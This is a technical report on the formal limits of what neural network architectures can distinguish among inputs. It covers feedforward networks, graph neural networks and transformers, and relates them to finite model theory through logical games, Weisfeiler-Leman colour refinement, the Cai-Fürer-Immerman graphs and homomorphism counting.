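# Formal limits on what a neural network can distinguish among inputs

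## What it means for a network to distinguish two inputs

A neural network computes a function that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A designer chooses the architecture, which is the kinds of layers, their order and how they connect. Training then sets the weights from data. Each setting of the weights yields one function, so an architecture corresponds to a class of functions. The study of expressiveness is concerned with which functions that class contains, regardless of how to find the weights that produce them.

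For many neural network architectures, there are pairs of different inputs that get the same output under every setting of the weights. If a task requires different outputs for such a pair, every network with that architecture is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, and more data or longer training will not help. Since 2019, researchers have described many such pairs exactly using finite model theory, the branch of logic that studies what formulas can express about finite objects such as graphs and strings. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, dates this branch to the 1980s, when logicians began to apply their tools to algorithms and computational complexity. Its results on networks are also relevant to verification, the attempt to prove that a network behaves as required on every allowed input.

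### The relation that a class of networks induces

Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, state the basic definition in a general form. Let F be a class of functions on a set of inputs. F distinguishes, or separates, two inputs x and y if at least one f in F has f(x) ≠ f(y). If no f in F does so, F identifies x and y. The identified pairs make up the relation

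ρ(F) = { (x, y) : f(x) = f(y) for every f in F }.

Given a set of functions F, let ρ(F) be the set of input pairs (x, y) with f(x) = f(y) for every f in F. This is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the inputs into groups, and every function in F is constant on each group. The separation power of F is the set of pairs outside ρ(F). Adding functions to F can shrink ρ(F) but never enlarge it.

Suppose a sequence of functions in F converges at every input to a function f. If each function in the sequence takes the same value at x and y, so does f. Therefore, if every function in F takes the same value at x and y, functions in F cannot approximate to arbitrary precision a target function that takes different values there.

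The definition allows a different network for each pair, so a class can separate every pair of inputs even if no single member separates them all. Suppose the inputs are the points of a plane and F contains all continuous functions from the plane to the real numbers. For any two distinct points, some function in F gives different values, so ρ(F) is equality. But no single function in F gives a different value at every point.

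### Feedforward networks and universal approximation

The simplest architecture is the feedforward network, a stack of layers that each turn a vector x into

σ(Ax + b).

Here A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of further weights (the biases), and σ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices are ReLU, which maps z to the larger of z and 0, and the sigmoid, which maps z to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The last layer often omits σ.

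For such networks ρ is equality. Given two different input vectors x and y, a linear layer with weights x − y produces outputs that differ by the squared distance between x and y, which is greater than zero. The universal approximation theorem gives a much stronger result. In the version used in Grohe's *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021), σ is any continuous function that is not a polynomial, and the target is any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of input vectors. For every ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within ε of the target everywhere on that set. The condition on σ is also necessary, as Pacini, Santin and colleagues note in *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025). If σ is a polynomial of degree k, a network with one hidden layer computes only polynomials of degree at most k, however wide it is.

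So a feedforward network on inputs of fixed dimension has no separation limit in principle. However, the theorem covers only a bounded region, and it doesn't limit the width of the hidden layer, which may be exponential in the length of the target's description. It also assumes a fixed number of inputs. A network with 100 input units cannot accept a 101st number, but graphs and sentences vary in size.

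### Separating, deciding and learning

Writers on expressiveness often conflate three questions: which pairs of inputs a class of networks can separate, which properties one fixed network can decide, and what a trained network does. A small example with whole numbers shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose the input is a single whole number n and the network is feedforward with sigmoid activation. One unit is enough to separate any two numbers, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing. Now suppose the network must decide whether n is even. A sensible criterion comes from *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto, 2024), which applies it to properties of graph nodes. For some fixed ε below 1/2, the output must be at least 1 − ε whenever the property holds and at most ε whenever it fails. By universal approximation, some network meets this criterion for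 all n up to 1,000, but no network meets it for every n. As n grows, every unit in the first hidden layer tends to a constant, and because the later layers are continuous, the output tends to a limit. The outputs for neighbouring numbers eventually become closer together than the required gap. ReLU networks also fail, because their output consists of finitely many straight pieces, and beyond the last bend a straight line cannot alternate between high and low.

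The standard terms for this contrast are uniform and non-uniform expressiveness. A property is uniformly expressible if one fixed network computes it correctly on inputs of every size, and non-uniformly expressible if the network may differ for each size. In the example, evenness is only non-uniformly expressible, with the bound on n as the size. Grohe (2023) notes in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* that the best-known theorems about graph networks concern whether they can tell two graphs apart, "a restricted form of expressiveness", and that these theorems are non-uniform because the separating network may depend on the graphs or at least on their size.

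Positive non-uniform results need care. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case from circuit theory, where each input length has its own circuit. Strings over a single symbol differ only in length. Any set of such strings, even one that no computer program can decide, therefore has a family of tiny circuits, because the circuit for each length can just output the right answer for that length. The difficulty is in choosing the right circuit for each length. Negative results don't have this problem. If no network in a class separates x from y, then no network in the class decides a property that x has and y lacks, uniformly or otherwise.

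Even if a class contains a function that separates two inputs, training may never reach it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) connects separation to training for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. For two fixed prompts, the paper considers the squared distance between the vectors that a transformer computes at their last positions, as a function of the weights. If every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. One weight setting that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to show that almost all settings do, and the paper constructs one for every pair. This still holds after training, because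 a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, almost surely never lands in the measure-zero set.

The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so with probability one a single trained network maps them all to different internal vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from these vectors to the model's output distributions.

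The theorem depends on its assumptions. A single ReLU unit that computes max(0, wx) gives 0 for both x = 1 and x = 2 whenever w is negative, which is half of all possible weights, even though any positive w separates the two inputs. Rounding the numbers also breaks the argument. Injectivity also doesn't guarantee different decisions. Two prompts with different vectors can still lead to the same yes or no, because the difference between the vectors may be minute or irrelevant to the task.

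### Architectures for graphs and strings

A message-passing graph neural network (GNN) gives every node v of a graph a vector h(v), which at the start encodes the node's label. Each layer replaces it by

h′(v) = comb( h(v), sum of h(w) over all neighbours w of v ),

where comb is a feedforward network that all nodes share. On a path of three nodes that all start with the value 1, the sums are 1, 2 and 1, so one layer can already tell the middle node from the ends. Some variants add a readout, which supplies comb with a third argument, the sum over all nodes of the graph. To produce one output for the whole graph, the network adds up the final node vectors and applies another feedforward network. Grohe takes summation as the standard way to aggregate; maximum and mean are also in use.

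A transformer works on a string. Each position i starts with a vector xᵢ, the sum of an encoding of its symbol and an encoding of the position itself. The central step is attention:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + O · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ,  where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) and sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d.

Q, K, V and O are weight matrices, and d is the dimension of the vectors Q xᵢ and K xⱼ. The score sᵢⱼ measures how well K xⱼ matches Q xᵢ, and the exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This is called soft attention, but theorists often study hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring position or positions. A feedforward network then acts on each xᵢ′ separately. Practical transformers run several attention heads in parallel and rescale the vectors between steps. In a language model, position i attends only to positions up to i.

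Both architectures apply the same weights at every node or position, which lets them accept inputs of any size. Their limits come from built-in symmetry, the use of fixed parameters on inputs of unbounded size, finite precision, and bounded depth.

The theory allows inputs of any length, although every deployed system has a maximum. Strobl and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the maximum keeps growing (their example, from 2023, is a context of 128,000 tokens) and that fixing it would make every language finite, which would erase the differences between language classes that the theory is meant to capture. The maximum still matters in practice, because a theorem about all lengths does not by itself establish the length at which a given network fails.

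Finite precision limits how many inputs a network can distinguish. A vector with a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible values, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least two inputs in any larger set must share a value. Rounding can also remove differences that exist in exact arithmetic. The sigmoids of 40 and 41 differ by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but both round to exactly 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

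Bounded depth means the number of layers stays the same however large the input is. In a GNN without readout, information moves one edge per layer, so after t layers a node's vector depends only on nodes at most t edges away. In a transformer, every position can read distant positions within a single layer, but the number of sequential steps is still constant. Writing out intermediate steps before an answer increases that number, because each new token adds another pass through the layers.

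### Symmetry, the most general case

Consider a network that processes a set of numbers by adding up a transformed copy of each:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g( h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) ).

Whatever g and h are, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) give the same output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Designers want this when the input represents a set. Attention is also a weighted sum, and a transformer is likewise insensitive to order if it has no position encodings and no restrictions on which positions may be read. Designers add position encodings to make the transformer sensitive to order.

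The form of the layers can also leave a network unable to distinguish inputs it was meant to distinguish. Suppose the network sums h(x) over the numbers in a collection. If h is the identity, the different collections (1, 3) and (2, 2) both sum to 4. If h(x) = x², the sums are 10 and 8. A general theory has to cover both intended and unintended pairs of indistinguishable inputs, and Pacini and colleagues provide one for a wide family of networks.

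Their setting is a finite group of rearrangements, such as all reorderings of n items or all rotations of a ring. A function is invariant if rearranging the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output rearranges in the same way as the input. The orbit of an input is the set of all its rearrangements under the group, and an invariant network must identify all members of an orbit. To find out what else it identifies, the paper turns a question about pairs into a question about zeros. Run two copies of a network with the same weights on x and y and subtract the results. The outcome is itself a network on the combined input (x, y), and the class identifies x and y exactly when all these difference networks give zero. The common zeros of networks with d layers can be worked out from those of networks with d − 1 layers, down to a single layer, where the task is to solve linear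 equations. The recursion is too slow for large cases, but it yields general facts:

- All continuous activation functions that are not polynomials give the same separation power.
- Repeating a layer of the same type (one that can also pass its input on unchanged) may add separation power up to some depth, after which further repetitions add none.
- The number of feature channels in the hidden layers has no effect.

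The last point looks odd until one recalls that the definition allows fresh weights for every pair.

The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), each arranged in a ring, are mirror images, but no rotation turns one into the other, so a network that is invariant only under rotation need not give them the same output. A convolutional network with filter width 1 still does, because it transforms each number separately and then sums the results. A network with filter width 2 can distinguish them. If it computes xᵢ + 10xᵢ₊₁ around the ring, the first input gives 21, 32 and 13, and the second gives 23, 12 and 31. Subtracting 31 from each value, applying ReLU and summing gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. If squaring replaces ReLU, the two outputs are equal for every choice of weights, which shows why the theorem excludes polynomials.

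Ideally, the network fails to distinguish two inputs only when they belong to the same orbit. A hidden layer with one unit for each element of the group is always enough to achieve this. For all reorderings of ten items, that means 3,628,800 units. Practical designs use smaller layers and may therefore also fail to distinguish some inputs from different orbits. The theory assumes layers with biases and a group that acts by permuting coordinates, so it does not cover every symmetric architecture in use.

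For shallow networks, ρ(F) does not determine which functions a class can approximate. Pacini and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose units each receive one number xᵢ and the total of all the numbers, followed by a sum. Such networks separate any two collections that are not reorderings of each other. Yet for three or more numbers they cannot approximate the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ, even though it is symmetric. For more than three numbers, this follows from the form of the output, which is a sum of n terms where term i depends only on xᵢ and the total. Raising one of the other numbers and lowering another by the same amount leaves term i unchanged, so its derivative in that direction is zero. Taking one such derivative for each term, in succession, therefore reduces the whole sum to zero. With a suitable choice of directions, the same derivatives reduce the product to 2 instead.

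Adding an ordinary fully connected network after the invariant network closes this gap. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* that the combination can approximate every continuous function that respects ρ. The invariant network outputs enough numbers to separate every pair of inputs that can be separated, and the fully connected network can approximate any continuous function of those numbers. In principle, the only obstacle for these designs is the pairs of inputs they cannot distinguish, but the theorem does not establish how wide the network must be or whether training will find it.

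Networks with one output per item need a finer relation. For example, a network that applies the same function to each number separately can distinguish any two different inputs by returning them unchanged, but its first output can never depend on the second number. Pacini and colleagues therefore define a separate relation for each output coordinate. This matters for GNNs, where whether two inputs can be distinguished can depend on whether the output is for one node or the whole graph.

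### Graphs and strings as logical structures

Logic can be applied to inputs represented as structures, where a structure is a set of elements together with relations among them. For a graph, the elements are the nodes, a relation E holds between x and y when an edge joins them, and one-place relations such as Red record the labels. For a string, the elements are the positions, the relation < gives their order, and a one-place relation for each symbol records where it occurs. For example, the string aab has positions 1, 2 and 3, with A holding at 1 and 2 and B holding at 3.

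First-order logic (FO) builds formulas from such relations and from equality, with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). The variables stand for elements of the structure. Strobl and colleagues give an example that amounts to

∀x ∀y ( A(x) ∧ B(y) → x < y ).

The formula means that for all positions x and y, if x carries an a and y carries a b, then x comes before y. It is true of every string over a and b in which all the a's come before all the b's, such as aab. It is false of aba, because the a at x = 3 comes after the b at y = 2.

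On graphs, ∃x ∃y ∃z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x) ) means that there are three nodes with an edge between each two, in other words a triangle. Quantifiers bind all three variables here, so the formula is a sentence, true or false of the graph as a whole. A formula with a free variable describes an element. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto use this one:

Blue(x) ∧ ∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃^(≥2)x ( E(y, x) ∧ Red(x) ) ).

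The formula is true of a node x when x is blue and has a neighbour y with at least two red neighbours. The counting quantifier ∃^(≥2) means "there are at least two". The inner quantifier reuses the name x for a new node, which is allowed because the formula doesn't refer to the old one again. Two quantifiers side by side can also use the same variable name. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) gives the example ∀p 0(p) ∨ ∀p 1(p) (notation slightly simplified), which means that every position carries a 0 or every position carries a 1. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that such sharing reduces the number of distinct variables a formula needs, and that number is a good measure of what a formula can distinguish.

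In all these examples the formulas describe the inputs. Grohe contrasts this with a different use of logic, in which the structure is the network itself, viewed as a graph with weighted edges, and formulas query its weights and behaviour.

A sentence assigns true or false to every structure, so it is a function on inputs, just as a network is. A set L of sentences therefore has its own relation ρ(L), which holds between two structures when exactly the same sentences of L are true of both. Logics and networks can then be compared through their relations. A class F of networks separates no more than L does if the output of each network depends only on which sentences of L are true of the input. Conversely, F separates at least as much as L if, whenever some sentence of L is true of one structure and false of another, some network in F gives the two structures different outputs.

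## How logic proves that two structures cannot be told apart

A logic separates two structures if at least one of its sentences is true in one structure and false in the other. Proving that it does not separate them therefore means ruling out every sentence of the logic, and there are infinitely many. Finite model theory does this with games in which two players compare the structures a few elements at a time. A winning strategy for one of the players proves that the structures agree on every sentence.

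### The Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game

The oldest of these games comes from work by Roland Fraïssé in 1954 and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht in 1961. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play a fixed number q of rounds on two structures A and B. In each round, Spoiler picks an element of either structure, and Duplicator answers with an element of the other. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the elements picked from A and B in round i. Duplicator wins if matching each aᵢ with bᵢ gives a partial isomorphism, which means that the matching preserves equality and every relation in both directions.

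On the strings aab and ab, Duplicator survives one round, because each string has a position with an a and a position with a b. Spoiler wins in two rounds by picking both a's of aab, because Duplicator would need two different a's in ab and there is only one. Spoiler's moves follow the sentence ∃x ∃y ( A(x) ∧ A(y) ∧ x < y ), which is true of aab and false of ab.

The quantifier depth of a formula is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another, so this sentence has depth 2. The general theorem is that Duplicator has a winning strategy for q rounds exactly when A and B satisfy the same first-order sentences of depth at most q.

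One direction of the proof turns a separating sentence into a strategy for Spoiler. Suppose some sentence of depth q is true of one structure and false of the other. It combines simpler sentences through "and", "or" and "not", so at least one of these simpler sentences must also be true of one structure and false of the other. Since "for all" is short for "there is no counterexample", we can assume that this simpler sentence has the form ∃x ψ(x). Spoiler picks an element that satisfies ψ in the structure where the sentence is true, and Duplicator has no element to pick in the other structure that satisfies ψ. Spoiler then repeats the step with ψ, whose depth is at most q − 1. When the quantifiers run out, the picked elements differ in an equality or a basic relation, and Duplicator has lost. Therefore, if Duplicator has a winning strategy, no sentence of depth q separates the two structures.

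The other direction uses the fact that a finite list of relations allows only finitely many formulas of a given depth and given free variables, if we count equivalent formulas once. One formula ψ can therefore state everything that formulas of depth q − 1 can express about Spoiler's element. If the structures agree on ∃x ψ(x), Duplicator can answer with an element that satisfies ψ in the other structure.

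The game gives a quick proof that no first-order sentence defines even size. Let A be a set of q elements and B a set of q + 1 elements, with no relations on either. Duplicator only has to preserve equality, by answering a repeated pick with the same element as before and a new pick with a new element. Both sets have enough elements to do this for q rounds, so they satisfy the same sentences of depth q. One set has even size and the other odd, so no sentence of depth q defines even size. Every first-order sentence has some finite depth, so the argument covers them all.

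This is a uniform failure, like that of the sigmoid network on even numbers. First-order logic can still separate any two finite structures unless they are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their elements. For a structure with n elements, one long sentence can list the elements, give every relation among them, and state that there are no others. On finite structures, the relation ρ of unrestricted first-order logic is therefore isomorphism. To match the coarser relations that neural networks induce, logicians must limit the resources that formulas can use.

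### Bounded variables and counting quantifiers

Quantifier depth is one such resource, and the number of variables is another. A formula can go a long way with few variables if it reuses them. Grohe gives the example of distance in a graph. If δₙ(x, y) means that x and y are at most n steps apart, then

δ₂ₙ(x, y) = ∃z ( δₙ(x, z) ∧ δₙ(z, y) )

doubles the distance. Inside δₙ(x, z) the variable y is free for reuse, and inside δₙ(z, y) the variable x is. Three variables and ten nested quantifiers therefore suffice for a distance of 1,024.

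The pebble game measures how many variables are needed to tell two structures apart. The players have k pairs of pebbles and no limit on the number of rounds. In each round, Spoiler takes a pebble, either unused or already on the board, and places it on an element of one structure. Duplicator then places its partner on an element of the other structure. Spoiler wins as soon as the map between paired elements is not a partial isomorphism. Each pair of pebbles corresponds to a variable, and moving the pair corresponds to quantifying that variable again. Duplicator can play forever exactly when the structures satisfy the same first-order sentences with at most k variables.

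On plain sets this logic is weak. With k pebble pairs, Duplicator can hold out forever on sets of k and k + 1 elements, because k pebbles never occupy more than k elements. The statement that a set has at least k + 1 elements needs k + 1 variables, all different from one another. A counting quantifier does the same work with a single variable:

∃^(≥4)x (x = x) ∧ ¬∃^(≥5)x (x = x)

is true of the sets with exactly four elements and no others. C^k is first-order logic with these quantifiers and at most k variables. As Grohe points out, counting quantifiers add nothing to what first-order logic can express if variables are unlimited, since "at least p" unfolds into p distinct variables. They change the price. The C^2 sentence ∀x ∃^(≥d)y E(x, y) means that every node has at least d neighbours, and any equivalent sentence without counting needs at least d + 1 variables and depth d + 1. The same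 unfolding shows that counting quantifiers do not make even size definable. Each sentence names fixed numbers, so there is a sentence for every size but none that covers all the even ones.

Neil Immerman and Eric Lander introduced a game for C^k in 1990. *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (Akbari, Souza and Garg, 2026) describes a round as follows. Spoiler selects a set X of elements in one structure, and Duplicator must select a set Y of the same size in the other. Spoiler then puts a pebble on an element of Y, and Duplicator must put the matching pebble on an element of X.

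An equivalent version, the bijective game, is often easier to use. A bijection is a one-to-one matching of all elements of one structure with all elements of the other, and it answers sets of every size at once. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2026), in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability*, give these rules for graphs G and H. If the graphs have different numbers of nodes, Spoiler wins at once. Otherwise each round has four steps:

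1. If all k pebble pairs are on the board, Spoiler removes one pair.
2. Duplicator presents a bijection f from the nodes of G to the nodes of H.
3. Spoiler chooses a node w of G, and a pebble pair goes on w and f(w).
4. Spoiler wins if the pebbled nodes no longer form a partial isomorphism.

Duplicator must choose the bijection f before knowing w, so Spoiler can exploit a difference in how many nodes satisfy a formula. If at least n nodes satisfy ψ in G but fewer than n do in H, every bijection sends some node that satisfies ψ to one that does not, and Spoiler chooses that node. Conversely, if the two positions agree on all formulas of C^k, then G and H have equally many nodes that fit each description such formulas can give of a further node. Duplicator can therefore match nodes with the same description and survive the round.

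### A ring of six nodes and two triangles

Let G be two separate triangles and let H be a ring of six nodes, both unlabelled. Each graph has six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours, but only H is connected.

Colour refinement is a simple way to look for a difference. It starts by giving each node v its label as a colour, and in each round replaces the colour c(v) by

c′(v) = ( c(v), {{ c(w) : w a neighbour of v }} ).

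The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection in which repetitions count. The procedure stops when a round splits no group of nodes with the same colour. It distinguishes two graphs if some colour occurs a different number of times in each. Message-passing GNNs can distinguish exactly the same pairs of graphs as this procedure.

All twelve nodes of G and H start with the same colour, say white. In round 1, every node has two white neighbours, so it receives the new colour (white, {{white, white}}). No group has split, so the procedure stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) shows that the same happens for any two unlabelled graphs that have the same number of nodes and in which every node has d neighbours.

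Deleting one edge from each graph changes the outcome. G becomes a triangle and a path of three nodes, and H becomes a path of six nodes. After round 1 each graph has two nodes with one neighbour and four nodes with two neighbours, so the counts still agree. Round 2 adds the neighbours' colours from round 1, which record how many neighbours those nodes have:

| Colour after round 2 | Triangle and path of three | Path of six |
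|---|---|---|
| One neighbour, which has two neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Two neighbours, each with one neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| Two neighbours, one with one neighbour and one with two | 0 | 2 |
| Two neighbours, each with two neighbours | 3 | 2 |

The counts now differ, and colour refinement has distinguished the graphs.

The bijective game with two pebble pairs proves that no C^2 sentence separates the original pair of graphs, however deep the sentence is and however large the numbers in its quantifiers. A single run that finds no difference does not prove this. In the first round, Duplicator presents any bijection. In each later round, at most one pair is on the board when Duplicator moves, on a node u of G and a node u′ of H. Each of these nodes has two neighbours and three non-neighbours. Duplicator presents a bijection that sends u to u′, neighbours of u to neighbours of u′, and non-neighbours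 to non-neighbours. Wherever Spoiler puts the second pair, equality and edges match. Spoiler must then remove a pair, which leaves one on the board, so Duplicator can repeat the strategy indefinitely and never loses.

With three variables the task is easy. The sentence

∃x ∃y ∃z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x) )

is true of the triangles and false of the ring, and it doesn't even use counting. In the game, Spoiler puts three pebbles on the corners of one triangle in three successive rounds. The ring has no three nodes with all the edges between them, so no choice of bijections saves Duplicator.

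### From coloured nodes to coloured tuples

The third variable helps because it brings a third node into view while two others stay fixed. The Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm of dimension k, or k-WL, builds this into colour refinement by colouring tuples of k nodes. For k of 2 or more, the first colour of a tuple v = (v₁, …, v_k) records which entries are equal, which have an edge between them, and their labels. Each round then computes

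c′(v) = ( c(v), {{ ( c(v[1→w]), …, c(v[k→w]) ) : w a node }} ),

where v[i→w] is the tuple v with its i-th entry replaced by w.

For k = 2, each pair of nodes in the running example starts with the label "equal", "edge" or "no edge". Let u and v be neighbours in one of the triangles. When w is the third corner, replacing either u or v with w gives an edge, so the pair's multiset contains the entry (edge, edge). In the ring, no w is adjacent to both ends of an edge, so the multiset of an edge never contains this entry. Therefore 2-WL distinguishes the graphs after one round.

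This agrees with a general 1992 theorem of Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman, which states that k-WL distinguishes two graphs exactly when some sentence of C^(k+1) does. The extra variable corresponds to w, since each comparison involves k + 1 nodes.

The bijective game with k + 1 pebble pairs connects the algorithm to the logic. Suppose k pairs sit on two tuples, v in one graph and v′ in the other, with the same final colour. Their multisets are then equal, so some bijection f gives v[i→w] and v′[i→f(w)] the same colour for every node w and every position i. Duplicator presents f, and Spoiler places the last pebble pair on some w and f(w). Spoiler must remove a pair before the next round. If Spoiler removes pair i, the remaining pebbles sit on v[i→w] and v′[i→f(w)], which again have the same colour. Any two pebbled nodes occur together in one of these tuples, so the position is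 always a partial isomorphism and Duplicator never loses.

If the colours of v and v′ differ, they first differ in some round t of the algorithm. If t ≥ 1, their multisets from round t − 1 must differ, so whatever bijection Duplicator presents, some w leads to a different colour at some position i in round t − 1. Spoiler chooses that w and later removes pair i, which moves one round closer to the start of the algorithm. By repeating this, Spoiler eventually reaches tuples whose initial colours differ, which means a mismatched edge, equality or label. According to Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth, the number of rounds of the algorithm, the number of rounds of the game and the quantifier depth needed to distinguish two graphs differ by at most k.

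Grohe stresses that, for k = 1, colour refinement is as powerful as C^2 at distinguishing whole graphs but weaker at distinguishing single nodes, because it collects colours only from neighbours. For example, a node in a lone triangle and a node in the six-node ring get the same colour in every round, although the C^2 sentence "there are at least four nodes" is true in the ring and false in the triangle. The logic that matches colour refinement on nodes is graded modal logic, the part of C^2 whose quantifiers range only over neighbours of the current node.

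The numbering of these algorithms is not standard. Schwarzentruber distinguishes the "folklore" version, described above, from an "oblivious" version. The oblivious version also colours k-tuples, but it collects a separate multiset for each position, so it does not record which replacements used the same w. Consider again the pair (u, v) joined by an edge. In both graphs, replacing u by each node in turn gives one "equal", two "edge" and three "no edge", and replacing v gives the same counts. The algorithm can detect the triangle only if it records both replacements together. Schwarzentruber proves that oblivious 2-WL is only as powerful as colour refinement. In general, oblivious k-WL corresponds to C^k and folklore k-WL to C^(k+1).

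A statement that a network is "as powerful as 3-WL" can therefore refer to C^3 or C^4. Akbari and colleagues adopt the folklore version and correctly pair k-WL with C^(k+1), but pair it with C^k a few lines later. In this report, k-WL always means the folklore version.

Even low dimensions distinguish many graphs. Immerman and Lander proved that colour refinement distinguishes any two trees that are not isomorphic, and the probability that it fails on two random graphs tends to zero as the graphs grow. Grohe reports that dimension 3 is enough for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. In *Computational Complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension*, Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer study the least k that suffices to distinguish a given graph from every graph not isomorphic to it. For a time, it was not known whether one fixed k might suffice for all graphs. Such a k would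 have given a polynomial-time test for isomorphism, since k-WL needs only about n^(k+1) log n steps on n nodes.

### The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction

Cai, Fürer and Immerman ruled this out in the same 1992 paper. For every k they built two non-isomorphic graphs that C^k cannot separate. Chen, Flum and Liu (2025), in *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs*, set out the construction, which starts from a connected base graph:

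1. Replace each node of the base graph by a gadget. For every edge at that node, the gadget has a pair of link nodes, a and a′. For every set m that contains an even number of those edges, it has one middle node.
2. Inside the gadget, join the middle node for m to a if m contains the edge that belongs to a, and to a′ if it doesn't.
3. Give each pair of link nodes its own colour, the same for a and a′.
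4. For every edge of the base graph, connect the two corresponding pairs of link nodes by two parallel edges, a to a and a′ to a′. The result is the graph X.
5. Make a copy of X and, at a single edge of the base graph, cross the two parallel edges, so that they run from a to a′ and from a′ to a. This crossing is the twist, and the result is the graph X̃.

A base node with three edges yields a gadget of ten nodes. Six are link nodes, and four are middle nodes, one for the empty set and one for each of the three pairs of edges.

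The gadget's symmetries depend on its having middle nodes only for even sets of edges. Suppose we swap a with a′ in some of the pairs, and let S be the set of edges that belong to those pairs. To preserve the connections, the middle node for each even set m must move to the middle node for the set of edges in exactly one of m and S. Since m is even, this new set is even exactly when S is. The gadget therefore has a symmetry that swaps the nodes within any two pairs and leaves the other pairs fixed, but none that swaps the nodes within only one pair.

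This symmetry lets the twist move. If the twist is on an edge at a gadget, swapping that edge's pair together with another of the gadget's pairs uncrosses that edge and crosses the edge of the other pair. Repeating this step carries the twist along any path of the base graph. Nothing in X̃ marks where we put the twist, and two twists would cancel out.

A parity count shows that no isomorphism from X to X̃ respects the colours. Such an isomorphism would swap an even number of pairs in each gadget, so the total number of swaps would be even. But the total can also be counted over the edges of the base graph. Each ordinary edge contributes 0 or 2 swaps, because the pairs at its ends either both swap or both stay. The one twisted edge contributes 1, because exactly one of its ends swaps. The total would therefore also be odd, which is a contradiction.

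With a triangle as the base graph, every gadget consists of two separate paths of three nodes. Without the twist, the paths join into two rings of nine nodes, and with the twist, they form one ring of eighteen. Shrinking each path to a single node leaves two triangles and a ring of six, so the running example is the smallest case of the construction with its colours removed.

In the game on X and X̃, Duplicator maintains a matching that is an isomorphism except for one fault at the twist, and keeps that fault away from the pebbles. When a pebble comes near, Duplicator moves the fault along a path of the base graph that avoids the pebbled gadgets. Duplicator can also prepare for every choice of w by building the bijection gadget by gadget, using for each gadget a matching whose fault lies elsewhere. In general, Spoiler can detect the twist and win only if the pebbles block every path along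 which the fault could move away.

The number of pebbles this takes depends on the treewidth of the base graph, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. A tree decomposition arranges sets of nodes, called bags, in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition of the graph. Trees with at least one edge have treewidth 1, rings have treewidth 2, and a square grid with k rows has treewidth k. Chen and colleagues prove that C^k fails to separate X from X̃ exactly when the treewidth of the base graph is at least k. Anuj Dawar and David Richerby had observed this earlier for the coloured graphs. The triangle has treewidth 2, so C^2 failed on the running example and C^3 succeeded.

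The construction needs small base graphs of large treewidth. Cai, Fürer and Immerman used expanders, which are sparse graphs so well connected that removing a few nodes never splits off a large part. Some expanders have three edges at every node and treewidth that grows in proportion to their size. The graphs X and X̃ built from them have a number of nodes linear in k, and each node has only three neighbours. Linear growth is the best possible up to a constant factor, because Spoiler can cover the whole graph once there are as many pebbles as nodes.

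A weakness of the original graphs is that the number of colours grows with k. The usual remedy replaces each colour with an extra piece of graph, which makes the size of the graphs quadratic in k instead of linear. Chen and colleagues show that the colours can be erased instead. X and X̃ remain non-isomorphic, C^k still cannot separate them, and their size stays linear in k.

A polynomial-time algorithm can nevertheless distinguish X from X̃. The parity argument amounts to a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The system has one unknown for each edge of the base graph and one equation for each node. Without a twist, each equation requires the unknowns at its node to add up to 0. The twist changes one right-hand side to 1. Each unknown occurs in exactly two equations, so adding all the equations gives 0 = 1, and the system has no solution. If we drop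 any one equation, the rest have a solution, so every smaller part of the system is consistent. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the contradiction. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth turn a much wider class of such systems into graphs in this way.

### Counting homomorphisms

Counting homomorphisms gives another description of which graphs k-WL can distinguish. A homomorphism from a graph F to a graph G maps the nodes of F to nodes of G so that every edge of F lands on an edge of G. Different nodes of F may land on the same node of G. In 1967 László Lovász proved that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every graph F has equally many homomorphisms to both. Zdeněk Dvořák proved in 2010 that k-WL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when this equality holds for every F of treewidth at most k.

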